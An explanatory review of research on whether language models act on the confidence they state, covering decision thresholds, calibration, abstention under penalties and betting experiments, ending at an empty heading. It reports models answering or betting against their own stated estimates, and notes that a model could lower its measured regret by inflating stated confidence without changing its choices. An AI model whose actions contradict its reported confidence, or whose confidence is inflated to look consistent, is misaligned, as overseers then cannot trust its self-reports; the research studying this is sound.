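# Do language models act on the confidence they state? Abstaining, betting, handing over and conceding when errors are costly

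## What would it mean for a model's choices to match its stated confidence?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate how likely they are to answer a question correctly or complete a task. A model may answer a chemistry question and add that it is 70% sure, or look at a programming job and estimate an 85% chance of finishing it. The probability that a model reports, in words or figures, is its *stated confidence*. Most researchers who study stated confidence have examined whether it is accurate. A smaller and more recent group has examined whether a model that reports a low chance of success acts on it by declining the question, refusing the bet, handing the job to somebody else or conceding to an opponent.

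Suppose a model states 70% confidence in an answer. A right answer will earn 1 point, a wrong one will cost 4, and abstaining (giving no answer) earns 0. Gains and losses like these are the *stakes*, whether anybody pays them out or the prompt merely describes them. If 70% is correct, answering wins 1 point seven times in ten and loses 4 points three times in ten, so the expected payoff of answering is

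$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$$

Abstaining is better by half a point. A model that states 70% and answers anyway has picked the worse option by its own estimate.

The same sum works for any penalty. Write *c* for the confidence and *λ* for the penalty. Answering has an expected payoff of *c* − (1 − *c*)*λ*, which rearranges to *c*(1 + *λ*) − *λ*, and this is above zero only when

$$c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

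That fraction is the *decision threshold*, the probability of success above which acting is better than not acting. With a penalty of 4, it is 4/5, or 0.8. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this payoff scheme in its RiskEval test, with penalties up to 100, where the threshold is 0.99. If a right answer earns something other than 1 point, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. A bet that can win 4 points or lose 1 is therefore worth taking when the probability of winning is above 20%.

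It matters most that a model's choices match its stated confidence when the model itself decides what to do. A company might let an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools as well as writing replies) proceed alone when it reports 95% confidence or more, and require a human to sign off below that. If separate software enforces the cut-off, the number only needs to be accurate. If the agent decides when to stop and ask, the number predicts its behaviour only to the extent that the agent acts on it. An opponent in a dispute who expects an agent to back down because it puts its chances at 40% is also relying on the agent to act on its stated confidence. So is a developer trying to work out why an agent misbehaves. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions.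 The agent may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient, and these faults need different fixes.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one, and some researchers ask for a percentage. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

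A second source is the set of probabilities a language model computes as it writes. Before each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a probability for every candidate. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can look up the probability the model gave to the option it chose. This is called *logit confidence*, after the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probabilities. It tends to need correction, so Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 separate questions to rescale theirs to match accuracy more closely.

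Logit confidence can change with the prompt even when the answer stays the same, which is a reason for caution about treating it as the model's real belief and the stated number as a report on that belief. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and read their token probabilities twice, once after the bare question and once inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Average logit confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 inside the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt also reversed which was better calibrated, stated or logit confidence.

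Agreement across repeated samples measures confidence without a self-report or access to the model's probabilities. If seven of ten replies to the same question agree, the confidence is taken to be 0.7. The measure is coarse when samples are few (two samples can only give 0.5 or 1), and a model that reasons at length has to generate another long chain of text for each extra sample.

In most studies, the model states its confidence after answering, which helps a reader decide whether to trust the answer. But a model deciding whether to take on a job needs an estimate before it starts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that an advance estimate can easily become an after-the-fact one, because a model that reasons before replying can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning and then "predict" that it will succeed. They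 had to turn hidden reasoning off to get true advance estimates on short coding tasks.

A model's estimate of whether it will succeed at a task may not improve once it has seen its own work. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work through long software-repair tasks and asked for a fresh estimate after every tool call. They expected later estimates to be better, but only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

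A model's stated confidence can also vary from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. A probability from one run may therefore disagree with a choice from another, even if the two would match within each run. Asking for both in one reply, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but stating a probability may then influence the choice. Yamin and colleagues kept the two in separate conversations for that reason. Neither design is clearly right, and the difference between them could explain some of the apparent conflict between studies.

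### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties describe how good a confidence figure is, and neither involves the model's choices. The first is *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the answers it marks 70% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence (commonly ten), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The best possible score is zero.

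*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to skip. A model that gets half its answers wrong, and states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one, has an AUROC of 1 but a calibration error of nearly 0.49. Rescaling the confidence values while preserving their order can correct the calibration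 error without changing AUROC.

Some sources of confidence also separate right answers from wrong ones better than others. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between sampled answers in three open models that reason before answering. On science and engineering questions, with two samples per question, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.758 and agreement reached 0.666. A plain average of the two reached 0.802, so each seems to hold some information that the other lacks.

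### Reading confidence off choices

We can also infer an agent's confidence from its choices alone, by asking it the same question at several penalties and seeing where it stops answering. If a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the expected payoff, answers when the penalty is 1 (threshold 0.5) and declines when the penalty is 4 (threshold 0.8), it must put its chance of being right between 0.5 and 0.8. That range is its *revealed confidence*. Testing a penalty of 2 (threshold two thirds) would narrow the range further, and an agent that states 70% ought to answer at that penalty too.

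Some patterns fit no probability at all. An agent that declines at a penalty of 1 and answers at a penalty of 4 would need a belief below 0.5 and above 0.8 at once. Real models do produce such patterns, if only because their output is partly random, so researchers usually work with a *response curve*: the probability that the model acts, plotted against its confidence. Smolin and Wilder fit the curve

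$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{logit}(z)$$

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and *z* is a belief inferred from the model's responses to many prompts about one case. The model's effective threshold is the belief at which it acts half the time, where logit(*z*) equals −*α*/*β*. The slope *β* measures how sharply it switches. If a model's effective threshold is exactly the correct 0.8, then at a belief of 0.7 it would answer less than 1% of the time with a slope of 10, but about a quarter of the time with a slope of 2. A single choice that contradicts the stated number may just be noise of this kind.

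Kumaran and colleagues fit a similar curve to find the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Their prompt gave no payoffs, only a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry, so the model set its own threshold. Smolin and Wilder did set the stakes, describing them as a probability threshold, as a bet, and as the relative costs of two kinds of error. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choice given a threshold of 20%, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, or an instruction that a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm. They built matching sets at 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The belief and the payoffs are the same in all three versions, so if a model switches at different points, the wording is affecting its choices.

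All of this depends on an assumption about what the agent wants. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that the same choice can fit different losses if the beliefs also differ. An agent that declines at a penalty of 1 may think its chance of being right is 40%, or it may think its chance is 60% but give a lost point twice the weight of a gained one, which raises its threshold to two thirds and makes declining sensible. Risk aversion, a preference for the safe option even when its expected payoff is somewhat lower, is therefore an alternative explanation whenever a model appears to ignore its stated confidence.

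Yamin and colleagues avoid the problem by using two weaker tests that assume no particular preferences. First, choices should shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. Second, once the stated probability is known, the choice should not help predict the truth. If a model's diagnoses help predict which patients are ill even among patients to whom it gave the same probability, the model used information that it did not report. Passing both tests shows only that some sensible agent with those beliefs could have made those choices.

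### Policy consistency and regret

When the payoffs are explicit, simpler scores are available. *Policy consistency* is the share of choices that match the best choice under the model's own stated confidence. *Regret* is the expected payoff lost by not making that best choice. In the opening case, the best choice is to abstain, worth 0, and answering is worth −0.5, so answering has a regret of 0.5. For the same gap between stated confidence and threshold, regret grows with the penalty, so Wang and colleagues divide it by 1 + *λ*. The result, *normalised regret*, equals that gap when the choice is not the best one, and zero otherwise. Here it is 0.5/5 = 0.1, the gap between 0.7 and 0.8.

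For a model that states 70% and answers whatever the penalty, the scores run as follows.

| Penalty | Threshold | Expected payoff of answering | Best choice | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | answer | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | answer | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.5 | abstain | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.0 | abstain | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −5.0 | abstain | 5.0 | 0.25 |

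Policy consistency counts small and large departures from the stated confidence equally, whereas regret reflects their size. Wang and colleagues tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano had similarly poor consistency (0.148 and 0.192), but their normalised regrets were 0.059 and 0.368. GPT-4.1-mini stated 91% confidence on average, just short of the thresholds for answering, while GPT-5-nano stated 51% and still answered. Both scores assume that the stated confidence is accurate, but GPT-4.1-mini was highly overconfident on these questions. A model can also lower its regret by stating higher confidence without changing its choices.

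### Miscalibration, mismatch and insensitivity to stakes

*Miscalibration* means that a model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions, answers them all, and gets 60 right. With 1 point for each right answer and a penalty of 4 for each wrong one, it scores 60 − 160 = −100 points, while abstaining throughout would have scored 0. Its choices still fit its stated confidence, because 0.9 is above the answering threshold of 0.8, so policy consistency is 1 and regret is 0.

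*Mismatch* means a model's choice does not fit its stated confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate. A model that states 70% on 100 questions and gets exactly 70 right is perfectly calibrated. If it answers them all at a penalty of 4 per wrong answer, it scores 70 − 120 = −50, with a policy consistency of 0 and a regret of 0.5 on every question.

*Insensitivity to stakes* means that a model's choice doesn't change when the penalty does. The model in the table is an example, though testing it only at penalties of 1 and 2 would not reveal the problem. An unchanging choice can be correct, since a model that states 97% confidence should answer in every row. A model that responds to stakes may still not match its stated confidence. If it states 70%, answers at penalties of 1, 2 and 4, and stops at 9, it is adjusting in the right direction but behaving as if its confidence were between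 80% and 90%. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs several penalties, with thresholds above and below the stated confidence.

A model can be fairly well calibrated and still fail to act on its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At penalties of 10 and above, its calibration error was only 0.089, but its policy consistency was 0.005. Its stated confidence averaged 68%, and it answered almost every question even though the threshold for answering was at least 91%.

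Qwen3-Next-Think showed the opposite pattern on Humanity's Last Exam. It was very poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.822 averaged over all penalties, but its policy consistency of 0.823 was the highest of the ten models on that test. Much of that consistency came from its overconfidence. The model stated 93% on average, and at that level answering is the consistent choice for any penalty up to about 13. When Wang and colleagues counted only the penalties of 10 and above, its consistency fell to 0.492. Even if the model had followed its stated confidence perfectly, it would have lost points overall because that confidence was so inflated.

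## Do models decline to answer when their stated confidence says they should?

On RiskEval, the test behind those figures, models hardly ever declined to answer, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues drew questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that are easy for most current models. Five of the ten models were cheaper commercial models from OpenAI and Google (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash). The other five were open models, including two that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think and Qwen3-Next-Think. Each model was tested on all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from each of the other two sets, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100.

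Wang and colleagues told each model that it was a careful expert test-taker, gave it the scoring rule, and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. A second model call extracted the decision and the number from the reply, and a third graded the answer. The model never saw the decision threshold, so at a penalty of 10 it had to work out that answering required about 91% confidence.

Models abstained about as often under the largest penalty for a wrong answer as under the smallest. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should have, since a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the models should have abstained more often as the penalty grew. Wang and colleagues then tried a second prompt, which told models to decide based on their confidence and to abstain if it was too low, but the results were almost identical.

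They conclude that models have a deep-seated habit of answering that simple prompting can't easily override. But they tested only two prompts, which is weak evidence, and both asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged abstaining. In other experiments, models have changed their behavior more. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of stated scoring rules in open models, describes earlier work in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though they still fell short of the best policy. Those models chose better when they faced the decision on its own, or when they answered, estimated their confidence and weighed the payoffs in separate steps.

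### What following the number would have earned

Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if software had kept only the answers whose stated confidence was above the threshold. The table shows results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Normalised utility is the average score per question divided by 1 + *λ*. Abstaining on every question scores 0, and getting every question wrong scores close to −1.

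| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Normalised utility, model's own choices | Normalised utility, threshold imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
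| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Imposing the threshold improved the results of all ten models, GPT-5-nano's by 0.685. But every figure in the last column is still below zero, as are the figures for the four models not shown, so a program that abstained on every question would have done better than any of them. Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. GPT-5-nano did best under the imposed rule because its stated confidence was so low that the rule made it abstain on almost every question.

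The GPQA Diamond results, averaged over all penalties, including small ones, are better evidence that stated confidence is useful. GPT-5-nano scored 0.156 when it chose whether to answer and 0.264 when the confidence threshold was imposed. Both scores are higher than it would have got by never answering, so the threshold must have kept correct answers as well as discarding wrong ones.

On GSM8K at high penalties, the rule made GPT-5-nano slightly worse. If a model answers every question and gets a share *a* of them right, its normalised utility is

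$$\frac{a - (1-a)\lambda}{1+\lambda} = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is its accuracy minus the threshold. GPT-5-nano answered nearly every GSM8K question, with an average stated confidence of 81%, and earned 0.005. The thresholds averaged about 0.96, so it must have been right about 96% of the time. It was underconfident, and by ignoring its own number it did a little better than the 0.002 it would have earned by following it.

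A model's real estimate may therefore be higher than the one it states, and its choices may fit the real one. Wang and colleagues accept this possibility, but it doesn't explain GPT-5-nano's results on GPQA Diamond. By the same arithmetic, the model was right only about 68% of the time there, so no accurate estimate, stated or hidden, could justify answering at thresholds above 90%.

### Near misses and clear failures

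GPT-4.1-mini has the lowest policy consistency of the commercial models, but its average stated confidence of 0.907 is only just below 10/11, or 0.909, the lowest threshold in the high-penalty group. If a model states a confidence of exactly 0.907 and answers at a penalty of 10, its expected payoff is 0.907 − 0.093 × 10 = −0.023, slightly worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining. Policy consistency counts that answer as a complete failure, but would count it as a success if the stated confidence were 0.91.

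Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, so a stated 90% may not differ meaningfully from a stated 91%. When many answers sit just under a threshold, a count of mismatches mostly measures whether rounding put the stated confidence above or below it, so normalised regret is the fairer measure.

The expected loss from answering below the threshold grows with the penalty. At a penalty of 100, the threshold is 0.990, and a model that answers with a stated confidence of 90.7% has an expected loss of 8.4 points. Dividing that loss by 1 + *λ* gives a gap of 0.083, which looks small only because the division removes the size of the stakes. So GPT-4.1-mini failed to respond to the penalty, but most of its actual losses came from overconfidence, since it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

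GPT-5-nano's choices conflict much more clearly with its stated confidence. At 50.6% confidence, answering has an expected payoff of −4.4 points at a penalty of 10 and −48.9 at a penalty of 100. Even at the lower penalty, its confidence is 40 percentage points below the break-even level, too large a gap for rounding to explain. At most 19% of its choices on Humanity's Last Exam were abstentions consistent with its stated confidence. The mismatch is nearly as clear for DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, which had an average stated confidence of 76% and a consistency of 11.9%.

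### Models that abstain when they are unsure

Kumaran and colleagues found models that abstained often, and more often when they were less confident. Their study has four phases, all using the same 1,000 factual questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B (a Google model whose internals can be inspected), DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain abstention, but it removed the model that behaved most like those in RiskEval.

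In the first phase, models had to choose one of the four answers and could not abstain. Kumaran and colleagues measured logit confidence and stated confidence in this phase, so neither could be a justification made up after the model decided whether to abstain.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose on 56.6% of questions. It got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, compared with 63.7% on the full set, a small gain for skipping more than half the questions. Logit confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it skipped than question difficulty, the question's subject and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. Near the middle of the curve relating confidence to abstention, 10 extra points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

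Gemma's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it abstained half the time, was 38.6%, so it kept answering at confidence levels where DeepSeek or Qwen would usually have abstained. Kumaran and colleagues report a threshold of 77% for GPT-4o, but that figure depends on which other variables the fit includes. The coefficients from their fit on confidence alone give a threshold of about 56%.

#### Changing the confidence from inside

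In the third phase, the researchers tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. They averaged its internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, over 25 questions with high confidence and over 25 with low confidence. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations at different strengths while the model worked through 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, compared with about 28% without any push.

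This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues picked the high- and low-confidence questions by subtracting the probability of the abstain option from the probability of the best answer. A direction built this way could partly represent readiness to abstain, which would help explain why pushing along it changes abstention.

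The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect ran through a shift in confidence and 26% through a change in the decision rule. They measured the confidence shift partly by the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma always picks its most probable option, so that measure is very close to the choice it is meant to explain. The experiment also used logit confidence throughout, so it doesn't establish that changing the number a model states would change how the model behaves.

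#### Setting the threshold in the prompt

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told models to judge privately how likely they were to be right, then to answer only if that was above a threshold *T*, which ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Otherwise the model was to pick the option that meant asking an all-knowing adviser. They modelled the results as

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_C C + \beta_D D$$

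where *C* is the logit confidence from the first phase, as a percentage, and *D* runs from 0 for the hardest questions to 1 for the easiest. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for *T* gives the instructed threshold at which a model abstains half the time. For Gemma, leaving *D* aside, this is

$$T^* = 1.0 + 0.66\,C$$

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have *T*\* = *C*. Gemma's weight of 0.66 means each extra point of confidence offset only two thirds of a point of threshold. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 54%.

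| Model | Abstained in second phase | Implicit threshold in second phase | Weight on confidence in fourth phase | *T*\* at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 39% | 0.66 | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |

The last column describes the hardest questions, because it leaves out the difficulty term. By that column, all four models are too cautious, the reverse of the result in RiskEval. On a question of average difficulty, the coefficients raise Gemma's figure to about 62% and DeepSeek's to about 96%, so DeepSeek is, if anything, slightly too willing to answer.

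GPT-4o is cautious either way. Its fitted rule is *T*\* = −97.6 + 1.80*C*, which reaches zero at a confidence of 54%. Below that confidence, it abstains more often than not even when the threshold is zero and it should answer everything. Consistent with this, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a result in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the instructed threshold was 10%.

Gemma's result also depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at every threshold below 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. They ran the main experiment with the paraphrase that made Gemma abstain every time at that threshold. The weight of 0.66 therefore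 describes Gemma under a prompt they chose because it worked. Under the original wording, Gemma would have looked as insensitive as the models in RiskEval.

#### Where stated confidence comes in

Most of these results concern logit confidence, but Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence added anything. It did in all four models, with and without an instructed threshold, even after they accounted for logit confidence and their other measures. The addition was tiny for DeepSeek in the fourth phase.

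Stated confidence was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60. The models' choices still partly followed it, and it predicted what a model would do better than it predicted whether the model was right. For Gemma, which had the lowest AUROC of the four, stated confidence predicted abstention in the second phase better than logit confidence did.

Neither confidence measure captures everything that drives abstention. Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase helped predict whether it would abstain in the second, even with both kinds of confidence held fixed (an AUROC of 0.77 for the part that neither explained). Kumaran and colleagues could not identify this extra information.

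### A convincing display changes the choice more than the number

If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below a fixed level, how often it abstained could change only if its confidence changed too. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports a case where models' choice of whether to answer changed a great deal but their stated confidence changed very little. Aggarwal asked 12 models whether an asset would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could answer with a probability (counted as commitment), search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody can know.

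Across 40 cases, models committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators, such as moving averages and trading volume. Their stated probabilities changed only slightly, from an average of 4.7 points away from 50% with the question alone to 7.7 points with the full panel, roughly the difference between saying 55% and saying 58%.

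In a smaller experiment, confidence rose more clearly. Aggarwal showed seven models cryptocurrency panels with 0, 2, 4 or 7 indicators and asked them to rate their predictive edge. As the number of indicators increased, commitment rose from 0% to 5.4%, 32.1% and 50.0%, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.1, 9.2 and 14.1. The probabilities that models stated in the main experiment barely moved, so how far confidence moves seems to depend on how the researcher asks for it.

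Whether the numbers in the panel were correct didn't seem to matter much. In another experiment, with 24 market events, Aggarwal replaced the indicators with values for the same asset from an earlier date, and in one version he also replaced the prices. Models committed on 37.6% of real panels, 38.3% of panels with false indicators and 36.8% of panels in which every number was false, compared with 24.5% at baseline. Aggarwal sometimes describes the baseline as having no panel, but his method section defines it as a short panel with a price, a recent change and two indicators, so the comparison may be between more and less detail.

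Individual models differed widely from these averages. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time on the baseline, 62.5% on real panels and 70.8% on panels with false indicators. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also rose sharply. Two OpenAI models and a Gemma model committed nearly every time, whatever they were shown. Four others never committed, although one of those mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read. Each model's rate also depended on the questions. On a different set about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Opus 4.8 committed 86.1% of the time with the fullest panel, and Haiku 4.5 never did.

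It's less clear that committing was a mistake. The prompt set no payoffs, so there is no decision threshold to compare with the stated confidence. A model that answers "53%" to a question about a coin flip has given the client nearly the right answer. Most of what Aggarwal calls commitment was a forecast close to even odds, since commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5% when he counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%. The forecasts were still slightly less accurate than saying 50% every time, with a mean squared error of 0.281 rather than 0.250.

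His control questions rule out the simple explanation that models misread the panels or answer everything. When he asked about facts visible in the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, the models answered 859 questions with one error and never declined a question they could answer. They were also able to decline the unpredictable questions, since the rate at which they committed to an answer fell to 10.2% when he had them classify whether a question was knowable before choosing whether to answer.

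As in RiskEval, an external rule did better than the models' own choices. For six open models on a mixed set of questions, a single cut-off on the edge they reported separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with 83.7% accuracy. The models' own decisions to answer or decline were right 67.9% of the time, or 73.9% if web searches don't count as errors. Aggarwal picked the cut-off that worked best on those same questions, so the 83.7% is somewhat inflated.

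### The same confidence, different cut-offs

All three studies are compatible with a model that abstains more on questions it is less sure of but sets its cut-off in the wrong place. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicts which questions a model skips. Wang and colleagues found that the cut-off hardly moves when the penalty changes. With Aggarwal's questions, the cut-off shifted when the display changed, even though the stakes and the difficulty of the forecast stayed the same.

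Changes in wording can shift abstention just as far. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how a prior claim was presented to models that answer from search results. With neutral evidence, having the user insist on the claim raised abstention by 41.3 percentage points in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Presenting the claim as the assistant's own confident statement lowered abstention by 31.9 points in a Gemma model. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the paper counted a model as abstaining if it said it couldn't confirm the user's claim. The experiment didn't measure confidence, but shifts of this size would outweigh most of the differences in confidence discussed here.

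A stated confidence of 70% is therefore little help in predicting whether a model will answer unless we also know the model and the prompt. At about that level of stated confidence, GPT-5-nano answered almost everything on GPQA Diamond, even when penalties were high. According to its fitted curve, GPT-4o with a logit confidence of 70% would abstain more than half the time at any instructed threshold above about 28%. The two cases use different measures of confidence, but that can't account for errors this large in opposite directions.

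It is unclear how far this applies to the newest models. The most recent model in RiskEval is Gemini-3-Flash, from December 2025, and GPT-4o is older. Aggarwal tested later models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but did not test how they respond to penalties.

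## Do models bet in line with the probabilities they state?

When a model declines a question, we learn only that its confidence fell below some cut-off. A bet tells us more because the bettor chooses both a side and a stake. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents amounts to a forecast of 40%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should buy Yes, and anyone who thinks it is lower should buy No at 60 cents. The side a bettor picks therefore shows whether they think the event is more or less likely than the price implies, and the size of the bet can show by how much.

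### How much to stake

The right stake depends on what the bettor wants. Suppose a bettor has $100, thinks an event has a 55% chance of happening, and can buy Yes contracts for 40 cents that pay $1 if it does. Spending the full $100 buys 250 contracts with an expected payout of $137.50, so a bettor who cares only about expected money stakes everything. The same bettor would also stake everything if they thought the chance was 41%, so the size of the bet reveals nothing about their belief beyond which side they favor at that price.

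A bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth is more careful, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. If this bettor stakes a fraction *f* of wealth on Yes at price *q*, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. With a belief of *p*, the average logarithm is highest when

$$f^* = \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

This rule is the *Kelly criterion*, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible over a long run of bets. Here it gives a stake of (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 25% of the bettor's wealth. Solving the rule for *p* gives the confidence revealed by a stake, *p* = *q* + *f*(1 − *q*). A bettor who follows the rule and stakes only $10 at this price is acting on a belief of 46%.

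A small stake can also come from doubt about the estimate. If the true chance is 45%, the contract is still cheap at 40 cents, but staking 25% of wealth every time makes wealth shrink in the long run. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) warns that the Kelly rule treats a forecaster's disagreement with the market as a real advantage, so it sets stakes far too high when the forecast is poor. For this reason, the trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount. In the example that is $6.25, which lets wealth grow even if the true chance is 45%. A researcher who assumed the full Kelly rule would misread that stake as a belief of about 44%. The side a model bets on is a safer test of its belief, because scaling down the stake doesn't change it.

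### Bets against the stated forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared seven models' forecasts with their bets. They took 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, and used the crowd's forecast as the market price. Each question had at least 100 forecasters and opened in 2025, after every model's training data ended. One question asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the crowd gave this a 45.4% chance. A later version of the paper, retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, adds an experiment on tool use.

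Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, all since superseded by newer models. They measured each model's belief in two ways. For stated confidence, they let the model analyse the question and finish with a probability. For logit confidence, they allowed only the answer "T" or "F" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the price and $100 to bet, and told it to maximise either expected money or expected log wealth.

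They first checked whether the models could work out a bet when the right belief was obvious. The models bet on a fair coin landing heads, at a price of either 25 or 75 cents. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral did so when maximising money, but were $8 to $21 off when maximising log wealth. Llama always chose the right side, but its bets were off by $33 to $50. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of the four cases, so its results on real questions are weak evidence of whether it follows its beliefs.

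On the Metaculus questions, every model bet on the side its own forecast favoured in at most 79% of cases, under either measure of belief and either goal. The GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than with them. GPT-4o had passed the coin-toss check perfectly, so a failure to understand betting can't easily explain its result.

Pal and colleagues also measured how far each bet was from the best bet under the model's own forecast, counting a bet on the other side as negative. When the goal was to maximize log wealth, most models were further from their own best bets than either of two baselines, one that never bets and one that always bets as if the chance were 50%.

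Better-calibrated models did not reliably bet more consistently. Pal and colleagues used 127 resolved questions to measure each model's accuracy and calibration, then ranked the models on each. With logit confidence, better-calibrated models tended to bet less consistently (rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 for the two goals). With stated confidence, the correlations were slightly positive (0.25 and 0.11). But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these establishes a trend.

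### Could the models be deferring to the market?

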